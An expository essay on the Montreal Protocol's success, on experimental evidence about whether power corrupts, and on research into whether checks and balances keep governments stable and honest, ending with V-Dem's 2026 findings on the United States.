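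The 1987 Montreal Protocol required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year had ten more years to comply, an early example in environmental law of a rule that varied with a country's level of use.

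Under an unusual rule, a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind even the members that voted against them. On this one matter, states accepted something close to what the Soviet Union had refused in 1946, a world authority without a veto. They have settled the changes by consensus so far, though the possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise.

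The treaty also made staying out less attractive as more countries joined. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their refrigerators, unless the non-member could show that it was keeping to the limits. In Hardin's pasture, a herdsman does best when he overgrazes while everybody else holds back, but under the trade rules each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers.

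Trade rules were not enough to bring in China and India, which joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund. The fund pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

Every country has since joined. By November 2026 members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because the old chemicals stay in the air for decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, but the Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong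 polar winds, and ozone levels inside it were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. The full 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year, also covers how ozone would respond if people sprayed particles into the stratosphere, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

### What slipped through

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so illegal production can be detected from abroad, whereas nuclear inspectors must enter a plant to find missing plutonium.

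Countries do not always close a gap in reported emissions once it is detected. The air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can explain. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members only encouraged one another to share data and asked for more research. They also agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, though an expert panel had estimated that it needed $1.23 to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

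The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that little would leak and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% of the chemicals escape, rather than the 0.5% officials had assumed. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

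Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some uses of CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, so in 2016 governments added them to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

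### Why ozone was an easy case

A few chemical companies in a small number of countries made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments could control the total by regulating a few dozen factories instead of refrigerator owners. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the supply, publicly supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop production. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a ban would create a market for them.

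The United States, the largest user of CFCs, also had good reason to act alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein cites an official American estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country joined. If removing an animal brought a herdsman about 65 times what he gave up, he would do it without coercion. The treaty's penalties and payments mattered mostly for countries with less to gain, and even there the sums were small.

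Carbon dioxide comes from the fuels that supply most of the world's energy, and no company could replace them the way DuPont replaced CFCs. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target.

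## Experiments on whether power corrupts, from 1972

Whether anyone should trust an authority strong enough to limit the world's carbon dioxide depends partly on what power does to the people who hold it. Acton answered by listing crimes of popes and monarchs, but such a list can't show whether power makes people worse, only lets them do what they already wanted to do, or attracts worse people. To separate these possibilities, psychologists had to assign power at random and observe how people behaved.

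### Managers and guards

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the American psychologist David Kipnis put students in charge of workers in a simulated business. Some of these managers could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while others had only the title and had to rely on persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis made their output the same for every manager. Managers with the extra powers tried more often to influence the workers, thought less of the same work, credited it to their own control and had less wish to meet the workers socially. The experiment suggests that power leads people to look down on those they control. But Kipnis gave the managers no way to enrich themselves, so he did not test whether they would steal.

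In a more famous study, in August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. Textbooks long presented this as proof that ordinary people turn cruel when given power.

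Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment no longer counts as good evidence that power corrupts. In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier described archival recordings and notes showing that Zimbardo's team told the guards how to make the prisoners feel powerless. The student who played the warden pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher, and one of the harshest guards later said he had been acting a part. Zimbardo also had no comparison group of guards without such instructions. When two British psychologists ran a similar prison for the BBC in 2001 without coaching the guards, the guards were uneasy about using their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

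### Real money, one follower or three

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues published a much better test in 2015, *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, in which students decided how much money other students in the same room would take home. They recruited 478 people at a Swiss business school, chose 162 of them at random as leaders and made the rest followers. Each leader had either one follower or three, and made one anonymous choice among either three or four ways of dividing the money. The money was counted in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

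| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal split | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Harmful | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very harmful (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The harmful options reduced the group's total earnings. In every version, the followers together lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained over the default. The instructions did not label any option harmful or generous, and leaders did not know that other versions existed.

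Leaders with one follower and three options had a predicted 39% chance of choosing a harmful division. The chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both. Because the researchers appointed leaders at random, the difference can't come from selfish people seeking the larger jobs. Leaders who saw only one version also had little chance to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

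It is less clear what the results mean for the idea that larger powers need tighter limits. With three followers, the leader still gained 50 points from the harmful option, but each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. Each follower was therefore safer under the leader who was more likely to take their money.

| Leaders with three options | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain from the harmful option | 50 | 50 |
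| Loss to each follower | 60 | 20 |
| Predicted chance of choosing it | 39% | 61% |
| Expected loss to each follower | 23 | 12 |
| Expected loss to all the leader's followers | 23 | 37 |

Three people who each have their own leader would expect to lose 70 points between them, while three people who share a leader would expect to lose 37. Bendahan and colleagues recognised that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person, and compared this to a politician who steals a little from every taxpayer. They kept the leader's gain fixed on purpose. If each follower had still lost 60 points, the leader's gain would have tripled, and they could not have separated the effect of more followers from the effect of more money. But a ruler of more people can usually take more, so the experiment leaves out one of the main ways scale might matter.

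The fourth option mixes freedom with temptation, because it also raised the most a leader could gain over the default from $2.80 to $8.40.

The range of power was also small. Bendahan and colleagues asked 90 other students to rate how powerful the leader seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings ran from 4.7 for the weakest version to 5.8 for the strongest. A straight line through 39% and 61% implies that each extra follower added 11 percentage points, in which case every leader of seven people would take the money. The effect must level off somewhere, but an experiment with only two data points can't show at how many followers that happens.

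No version included a check on the leaders, either. Followers could not object, and leaders ran no risk of exposure or punishment. The experiments tested what people do with unchecked power, so Bendahan and colleagues' advice to keep leaders in check goes beyond the results. They suggested adding a chance of getting caught in later experiments.

### Breaking a rule they had endorsed

The same researchers' second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had helped set. Before appointing any leaders, they asked 270 students what a responsible leader would do. About 81% chose the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the harmful option, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. They also measured each student's selfishness in a separate game with real stakes.

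The analysis covered 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. They all started with one follower and three options. For 72 of them, chosen at random, the researchers added two followers in the second stage and a fourth, very harmful option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. The leaders earned $59 on average, a serious amount for students.

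Nearly all the leaders had said that a responsible leader would not choose the harmful option. Among these, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the second and third stages, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. So more power made people more likely to break a rule they had endorsed. But more than half of the leaders with constant power, who had only one follower, also broke it at least once.

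Most of the increase came with the last step. Among leaders whose power grew, the predicted chance of making a harmful choice in all five rounds rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% when they gained followers, and then to 39% when they gained the more lucrative option. Among the others it stayed between 13% and 15%. The rise from 20% to 25% could be due to chance, so this experiment provides much stronger evidence about freedom and temptation than about the number of people under a leader.

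Honesty protected against the effects of power less than Bendahan and colleagues expected. Students who scored high on honesty in a personality test made fewer harmful choices at the start, but extra power increased their harmful choices about as much as other participants'. This counts against relying on good character alone, at least when the sums are small and nobody is watching.

Leaders with high testosterone, measured in saliva weeks earlier, responded more strongly to extra power than those with low levels. That finding is less secure because the researchers couldn't randomly assign natural hormone levels, and because it rests on splitting 168 leaders into smaller groups. The men also had, on average, more than five times as much testosterone as the women, so the hormone's effect is hard to separate from other differences between the sexes, although the researchers tried to do so statistically.

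### A follow-up that found less

Giurge and colleagues used the payoffs from the first Swiss experiment in their later study of business students, with euros in place of francs. They analyzed 149 of their 177 leaders, excluding the rest mostly because they had failed questionnaire checks or their sessions were too small to be anonymous. Between learning their role and dividing the money, the leaders worked through three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal dose of painkillers to a suffering patient. The researchers scored how much weight the leaders gave to general principles rather than self-interest or convention.

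Leaders of three people scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale where the average was 39, but they did not take more money.

| Share choosing a harmful option | Bendahan and colleagues (predicted) | Giurge and colleagues (counted) |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

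Across the three-option and four-option versions combined, 39% of Giurge and colleagues' leaders with one follower made a harmful choice, as did 36% of those with three. With so few leaders, the true effect of the extra followers could be anywhere from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The rise in Switzerland, about 20 points, is outside that range. Unlike the effect of extra followers, the effect of the fourth option appeared in both experiments.

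Several differences might explain the gap. The moral dilemmas may have made leaders more scrupulous just before they divided the money. The Swiss leaders also sat in full classrooms, while Giurge and colleagues ran small sessions and suggest that leaders in them may have noticed how helpless their followers were. In earlier bargaining experiments, people behaved more selfishly as their power over a partner grew, but the effect shrank when the partner was completely powerless, perhaps because they then felt responsible for the partner. If so, giving subordinates a weak means of resistance could make leaders see them as opponents rather than as people to look after, and leave them worse off than if they had none.

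The researchers had excluded 14 leaders because their sessions were too small, 12 of whom had only one other student in the session. When the researchers put these leaders back in, the fourth option no longer had a statistically significant effect on selfish choices. They suggest that people may hold back when they can identify whom they are taking from. This is a guess based on very few people, but it fits Brutus's worry in 1787 about rulers too distant to know the citizens. Scale may matter partly because people with power over many others don't know most of them.

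### Does power amplify what is already there?

Psychologists have run hundreds of other experiments and surveys on power, many of them testing a theory that Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed in 2003. According to the theory, powerful people pay attention to rewards, think quickly, feel good and act without inhibition, whereas people without power watch for threats and hold back. The largest test of the theory is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey. It combines 1,712 estimates from 813 groups, with 269,534 participants in all.

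The pooled results supported the theory. They also showed that power is linked more strongly to boldness than to a loss of caution, and that it affects behaviour mainly through people's feelings. But boldness is not the same as corruption, since it includes speaking up in a meeting as well as harassing an employee. In *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from his university's W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey compares power to caffeine, which strengthens whatever is already there. He cites evidence that powerful people are more likely to help others, as well as to be aggressive and take risks.

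Sabey's reading differs from Acton's, since it implies that power would make a kind person kinder. The Swiss result on honesty fits it badly, because honest students should then have become more honest as their power grew. Even if Sabey is right that power amplifies people's traits, that alone is no reason to check larger powers more strictly, since the good that checks delay would grow as fast as the harm they prevent.

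People's sense of their own power can also differ from the power they hold. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 estimates from 154 papers and found that feeling powerful explains behaviour better than holding a powerful position. After they controlled for that feeling, a powerful position was associated with slightly more inhibition, not less. So a minister who feels powerless may behave more cautiously than a clerk who feels powerful. Rules based on the size of an office or company can therefore match the harm someone could do much more closely than they match that person's state of mind.

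### Memories of power and invented data

Pooling studies averages out random errors, but it can't remove a mistake that many of the studies share. Giurge and colleagues point out that most of the experiments they reviewed either asked people to remember having power or gave them the role of manager or subordinate. In the memory version, half the participants write about a time they had power over somebody, and half about a time somebody had power over them. Both groups can probably guess what the researcher is interested in and may act as they think a powerful or powerless person should, which psychologists call a demand effect. Remembering past power, such as power over a younger brother, is also not the same as having power now.

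Giurge and colleagues see the same weakness in several experiments on the other side, which found that power makes people feel more responsible. The Swiss design avoids most of the problem because it gives leaders real control over real money and never mentions power. Its two experiments are therefore more informative than their size suggests, but the conflict over the number of followers also matters more, since few other studies are as well designed.

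Fraud is another reason for caution. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who wrote several papers about power, invented data for years until three young researchers at Tilburg University reported him in 2011. Committees from the three universities where he had worked examined his publications and jointly concluded that science had failed on a major scale in the circles around him, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee, counted 55 fraudulent papers among 137, another 10 with serious evidence of fraud, and 10 doctoral dissertations that were at least partly fraudulent.

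The fraud did less damage to the research on power than those totals suggest. *Falende wetenschap* ("Failing Science"), the 2012 report of the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, gives the full list of frauds. One paper on it was by Stapel and Joris Lammers, a psychologist who had written his dissertation on power, but it was about racial bias in legal decisions, and its data supposedly came from judges. The list does not include their 2009 paper on how power affects moral reasoning, or a 2010 paper with Adam Galinsky which reported that powerful people judge others' cheating more harshly while cheating more themselves. The committees also found no fraud in Lammers's dissertation and cleared all of Stapel's co-authors of complicity.

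A paper can be absent from the list and still be unreliable, because the committees also found careless methods in work that wasn't fraudulent, including some that Stapel's colleagues and journal editors had let pass. The two papers on power and morality need independent replication before anyone gives them much weight.

### Culture and ambition

Most participants in this research have come from Western countries. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies, including one that compared people in Britain and China. They measured abuse of discretion and bribe-taking as well as attitudes. Among people with an individualist outlook, those with power were more corrupt than those without it, but the reverse was true among people with a collectivist outlook, who put more weight on their group.

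If that is right, Acton's sentence describes some societies better than others, and Kohr was wrong to dismiss culture as a cause of abuse. But the four studies had only 447 participants in total. Dividing an average study by both power and outlook leaves about 28 people in each group, too few to settle a question about whole cultures. Wei and Jiao also found that feeling powerful affected behaviour more where people accept unequal power more readily, as they often do in collectivist countries. Both results can be true, because bold behaviour need not be corrupt.

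The remaining possibility is that power attracts people who would behave badly anyway. Psychologists have tested this by measuring dominance, a tendency to be forceful and insist on getting one's way. In a group of 179 employed adults, supervisors scored higher on dominance than other staff, and dominant people were more likely to lie about the result of a dice game to qualify for better-paid work. In a survey during the pandemic, supervisors admitted to breaking more lockdown rules than other employees did. After the researchers allowed for dominance, the link between power and dishonesty was no longer statistically significant in either group, and they concluded that selection explains why the powerful so often seem dishonest.

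Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Allowing for dominance reduced the estimated effect of power by only about a sixth in each case, just enough that it was no longer statistically significant by the usual cut-off. Dominant people do seem to be more dishonest and more common in positions of power, but on these figures that explains only a small part of the difference between supervisors and everyone else.

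Selection and corruption call for different remedies. Short terms should help if holding office makes people worse, but if bad people seek office, it helps to choose officials in a way that ambition can't influence. The Athenians filled most of their offices by lot. Leaders in the Swiss experiments were also chosen by lot, but most of those with three followers in the first experiment still took the extra money.

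## Evidence on whether checks keep governments stable and honest, from 1989

The experiments on power gave nobody the means to stop a leader, so they couldn't show whether checks work. Economists and political scientists have instead studied the records of real governments. Defenders of checks tend to claim that checks make government stable, reduce abuse and have few drawbacks. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a legislature could keep a country calm while ministers steal, or could prevent the theft but also block nearly everything else the government tries to do.

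### A king nobody could hold to his word

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked why lenders who had distrusted English kings for most of the seventeenth century offered the government enormous sums after 1688. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, then paid nothing for several years. The lenders did not recover their money until 1628. In 1640 his son's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. A merchant could hardly win in court, because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him. Kings found it hard to borrow because they could break their promises freely, which made those promises nearly worthless to lenders.

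In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II. Parliament then gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, it could audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also tied each new long-term loan to a particular tax, so that the king could not decide each year whether to pay the interest.

| | 1688 | 1697 |
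|---|---|---|
| Government spending | £1.8 million | £7.9 million |
| Government debt | about £1 million | £16.7 million |
| Debt as a share of national income | 2–3% | about 40% |

The interest rate on long-term loans to the English government fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that the new limits had made the government's promises believable. The limits also made the English state far more powerful, since it could now afford a long war against France. This case suggests that checks meant to keep a government weak may strengthen it instead.

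This evidence comes from one country and one revolution, and other things changed at the same time. The war gave the government a reason to borrow. William was Dutch, and the Dutch were already borrowing at 4%. The 14% loan came five years after the revolution, so lenders were evidently not convinced immediately. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), describes critics who say the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that property rights were not much more secure after it. Cox still thinks the constitution mattered, but credits a different set of reforms. The sudden growth of the debt is hard to explain without some change in lenders' trust, but the fall in interest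 rates is weaker evidence because it took so long.

### Who comes next

Gary Cox and Barry Weingast later looked for the same effect across many countries. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Politics of Economic Growth and Stability* (2015), they sorted governments separately by whether the legislature could restrain the chief executive and by whether elections were competitive. Cuba in 1910 had elections but few checks on its president, whereas Britain in the late nineteenth century had a strong parliament under a monarch. They concluded that a strong legislature does more for steady growth than competitive elections do.

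Their explanation starts with investors, who can put money into a country, send it abroad or hoard it. If enough of them trust the government not to seize their wealth, money flows in, the economy grows and the ruler is safer. If too few do, the economy shrinks, discontent rises and the ruler's hold weakens. Both conditions sustain themselves. When power changes hands in a country with a weak legislature, the change is more likely to be violent. A plausible reason is that a new ruler whom nobody can restrain can ruin everyone who did well under the last one, which gives the losers strong reason to fight.

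Arezki and Fetzer (2019) found a related pattern in monthly records of political instability covering more than fifty years. Changes of leader are associated with lower growth, mainly through lower investment, and the link is weaker in countries with democratic institutions. But recessions can also bring down leaders, and countries may keep strong legislatures because they happened to avoid crises. Neither study can fully rule this out, since legislatures aren't assigned to countries at random.

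### Fewer very good years and fewer very bad ones

*Institutions, Volatility and Investment* (Besley and Mueller, 2017) tested causation better by following the same countries before and after their constraints on the executive changed. It used the Polity project's seven-point scale and counted constraints as strong only at the top score, when other bodies have at least as much authority as the executive in most areas. Only a fifth of the yearly country scores since 1950 are that high. Thirty-three countries, including Poland, Argentina and Turkey, gained or lost strong constraints between 1983 and 2012.

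| Growth in income per head, 1970–2010 | Weak constraints | Strong constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Variance | about 3.5 times as high | |
| Share of years in which the economy shrank | 32% | 22% |

The difference in average growth could easily be chance, but the difference in variance probably is not. A variance 3.5 times as large means swings about 1.9 times as large. Besley and Mueller explain the pattern with a simple model in which a legislature can move the executive's policy closer to the existing one. Suppose an unchecked president is equally likely to choose policies that produce growth of 6% or −2%, and existing policy would give 2%. If the legislature forces a compromise halfway back to existing policy, growth will be 4% or 0%. In this example the legislature weakens good policies as often as bad ones, so average growth is still 2%, but the swings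 are half as large.

Investors seem to value stability. Dutch companies' investment in a country rose by between 82% and 90% after it adopted strong constraints, and data covering investors from other countries showed smaller rises of 39% and 52%. Investment had not been rising before the change and rose a year after it, as expected if the constraints were the cause. Besley and Mueller also controlled for membership of the European Union, trade barriers and political turmoil. However, countries that reform their constitutions usually make many other reforms too, and Polity's coders may give higher scores to countries that are doing well. To avoid such subjective ratings, Eicher, García-Peñalosa and Kuenzel (2015) coded the texts of constitutions directly, and found that rules constraining the executive are crucial for sound economic institutions.

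Nearly all the gain in investment came with the last step on the scale, from 6 to 7. If that is right, a moderately strong legislature does little to raise investors' confidence, and a government that tightens its checks gradually may see no benefit until it has nearly finished.

### Mayors, roads and auditors

The evidence that checks reduce abuse is better, because governments have sometimes chosen at random whom to inspect. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing their use of federal money. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors have to face the voters again. In a 2011 paper, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audit reports on nearly 500 municipalities and found that the share of money that went missing was 27% lower under first-term mayors.

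The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited, but not which had first-term mayors. Mayors who have won twice may be more skilled at both governing and stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and looked separately at towns where the previous election had been very close. The gap remained, and it was larger where courts were less likely to punish a mayor, which suggests that elections matter most when other checks are weak.

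Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He told some villages, chosen at random, that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Once the roads were built, engineers dug samples from each one to estimate its real cost. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, and the promise cut this by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending made little difference on average. In the villages that expected an audit, officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which is harder to find in the accounts.

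Later studies found smaller, temporary or unintended effects. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan reported in 2018 that Brazilian towns audited before had 8% less corruption than towns audited for the first time. The audits made later legal action about 20% more likely, and the three economists thought fear of the courts reduced corruption more than fear of the voters did. In Puerto Rico, Gustavo Bobonis and two colleagues found that audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but some years later the same towns were as corrupt as the others. Voters had rewarded mayors who behaved well under inspection, and some of those mayors stopped behaving well afterwards. In Chile, auditors looked hardest at contracts awarded by competitive auction, because auctions have to follow more rules. Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz found that audited officials then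 held fewer auctions and gave more contracts directly to firms they chose.

Checks on local officials can reduce theft, by between a tenth and a third in the better studies. But the auditors in Brazil and Indonesia worked for a higher level of government, and the mayors and village heads they audited could not refuse to open the books, whereas a president can dismiss auditors. This is the hardest gap to close in the argument that checks should be strictest on the largest powers, because the best evidence comes from local officials.

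### The price of a veto

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the standard account of how checks make policy harder to change in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Each will accept only changes that bring the policy closer to what it wants. If the tax rate is 30% and a single ruler would prefer 20%, the ruler would accept anything from 10% to 30%. Adding a legislature that prefers 26% narrows the possible changes to the range it would accept, 22% to 30%. Adding a court or a second chamber that wants 35% makes any change impossible.

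This is good only if 30% was a sensible rate, because more veto players protect bad policies as much as good ones. The effect also depends on how much the veto players disagree. Adding a fourth body, one that prefers 23%, to the first two would have changed nothing. Tsebelis therefore made no general prediction about whether vetoes help the economy.

The statistical results are mixed, as his theory would suggest. Henisz found that how easily a government can change policy robustly predicts differences in growth between countries. Hanson (2014), in *Forging then Taming Leviathan*, used data on up to 84 countries from 1960 to 2005 and found that the effect of checks depends on how rich a country is. In rich countries, checks go with faster growth, especially in productivity. In poor countries, they make no difference to productivity or investment, while a state's basic ability to keep order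 and enforce its laws makes a large difference to both. Hanson argues that poor countries can grow by copying methods that already work, which a capable government can organise, whereas rich countries have to invent new methods, which officials are bad at choosing. England in 1688 had one of the world's more advanced economies, so its experience may be a poor guide for countries that are far behind.

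*Executive Constraints and Economic Growth* (Alvarez Barreno, 2025) disputes Cox and Weingast's claim that legislatures matter more than elections. Using similar codings of Polity data on 156 countries, Alvarez Barreno found that strong legislatures were associated with more private investment, but had no detectable effect on income per head once he controlled for competitive elections. Elections were associated with incomes about 0.8% higher in the short run and about 31% higher in the long run, though the margin of error on the long-run figure runs from roughly zero to 60%. He thinks elections raise incomes by making governments spend more on schools and health. Both sides could be right, because Cox and Weingast were mostly interested in stability and Alvarez Barreno measured the level of income.

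Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti studied countries that had been forced to devalue their currency, a crisis in which one would expect vetoes to do the most harm. How quickly a country recovered depended more on how broad a public the chief executive had to answer to than on how many obstacles new policies faced. A government may therefore be able to act fast and still be accountable. Michael Touchton argued in *Benefits of Balance* that even the conflicts that lead to deadlock may have made government policy more credible in 20 Latin American countries between 1996 and 2012.

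### Presidents against congresses

Hobbes made the most serious charge against checks, that divided power ends in conflict. Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist, revived it in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990). In a parliamentary system, the legislature can replace a prime minister it no longer supports. In a presidential system, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, for fixed terms. Each can claim to speak for the people, and there is no democratic principle for deciding which should win when they disagree. Neither can easily remove the other, so a conflict may last for years until the army ends it. Linz had cases like Chile in mind, where Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 with just over a third of the vote, fought a hostile congress for three years and fell to a military coup in September 1973.

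José Antonio Cheibub studied democracies from 1946 to 2002 and found that presidential ones were more than twice as likely as parliamentary ones to break down in any given year. He did not think deadlock was the reason, because democracy was no more likely to collapse under presidents without a majority in congress than under presidents with one. Countries that had just emerged from military rule were much more likely to adopt a presidential system, and their armies were more likely to take power again. Once he took this into account, the difference between the systems largely disappeared.

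Chile still partly supports Linz's argument, because the conflict there was real and the constitution gave neither side a quick lawful way to end it. But Cheibub's evidence suggests that checks are dangerous mainly where an army is willing to intervene to end a deadlock.

### Why voters might vote checks away

Voters often help to remove checks on government, which is odd if checks reduce theft. In 1999, Venezuelans approved a constitution that strengthened the president, with 72% of the vote. Ecuadorians did the same in 2008 with 64%, and Bolivians in 2009 with 61%. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik argued that voters do this because a president who cannot take anything for himself is cheap to bribe.

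The numbers here are an illustration of their model and not their own. A poor majority elects a president from among themselves. The government can tax everyone and share out the money, and since the rich pay more tax, the poor can gain up to 100. The president cares about the poor's gain, but he also wants money, and each extra unit of money matters less to him the more he has. Let his satisfaction be

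10 × √(his money) + the poor's gain.

Without checks, he takes money from the budget until one more unit for himself is worth as much to him as one more unit for the poor. He takes 25 and leaves the poor with 75.

With checks, he and the legislature stop each other from taking anything, and the poor gain the full 100. But suppose the rich are organised well enough to bribe him. He has nothing, so a payment of 25 is worth 10 × √25 = 50 to him, and in return he will accept a cut of 50 in what the poor receive. The rich pay 25 in bribes and 50 in extra taxes, a total of 75 instead of 100.

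The same bribe would fail without checks. The president already has 25, and another 25 would raise his satisfaction by only about 21. In return, he would cut the poor's gain by at most about 21, so the rich would pay 25 to save about 21.

| The poor's gain | The rich cannot bribe | The rich can bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 100 | 50 |
| No checks | 75 | 75 |

Poor voters who want the highest average gain should therefore vote against checks if they think the chance of bribery is above 50%. If they could gain at most 40 from taxing the rich, the unchecked president would still take 25, so they should vote against checks only if they think the chance of bribery is above about 63%. This fits the general result that Acemoglu and his colleagues proved, that checks are less popular where the rich are well organised, and where inequality and possible taxes are high.

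The model explains persuasively why reasonable people would vote this way, and it helps correct the view that such voters have simply been fooled. Its weakness is that it leaves out what can happen after the vote. A president without checks can also use his power to avoid losing the next election, and then nothing limits him to 25. Venezuela is now among the least democratic countries in the world.

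Party loyalty is a rival explanation. In experiments with American voters, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found in 2020 that only a small fraction would abandon their own party's candidate for taking an undemocratic position. The rest need not want weaker checks, since they may dislike what a president does to Congress but dislike the other party more.

### Where checks are weakening

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, runs the largest effort to track such changes. Experts on each country, typically five or more for each question, score matters such as whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. V-Dem combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1.

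*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that legislative constraints on the executive had weakened substantially in 21 countries since 2015 and strengthened in four. It counts 44 countries as moving towards autocracy, and in roughly half of those the government has increasingly undermined checks and balances. Media censorship is more common, occurring in 32 of the 44. The report's wording is bleak, but V-Dem's own steering committee pointed out that most countries are about as democratic as they were ten years ago.

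The United States had the largest fall of any country in 2025.

| Index for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Liberal democracy overall | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Nord and colleagues say that legislative constraints fell by a third, though their own figures show a fall of 29%. They attribute this to a Republican Congress deferring to a Republican president. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had granted, and dismissed inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The courts resisted more than Congress did, but when the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law.

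Madison had relied on members of Congress to defend the powers of their own branch. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians mostly compete as members of parties, so Congress checks a president of the other party much harder than one of its own. The 2025 scores fit this argument. They also show a weakness in measuring checks by counting vetoes, since Congress had as many constitutional powers in 2025 as in 2024.

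The scores depend on experts' judgement, which a shared mood can skew. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng used measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's uncertainty range for American liberal democracy in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, but even the top of that range is far below the 2024 figure. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789, only 36 record a bigger one-year fall than the American one in 2025, the largest being in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. The Pew Research Center compared V-Dem's rating with two others, and all three showed American democracy weakening, with notable declines in 2025.

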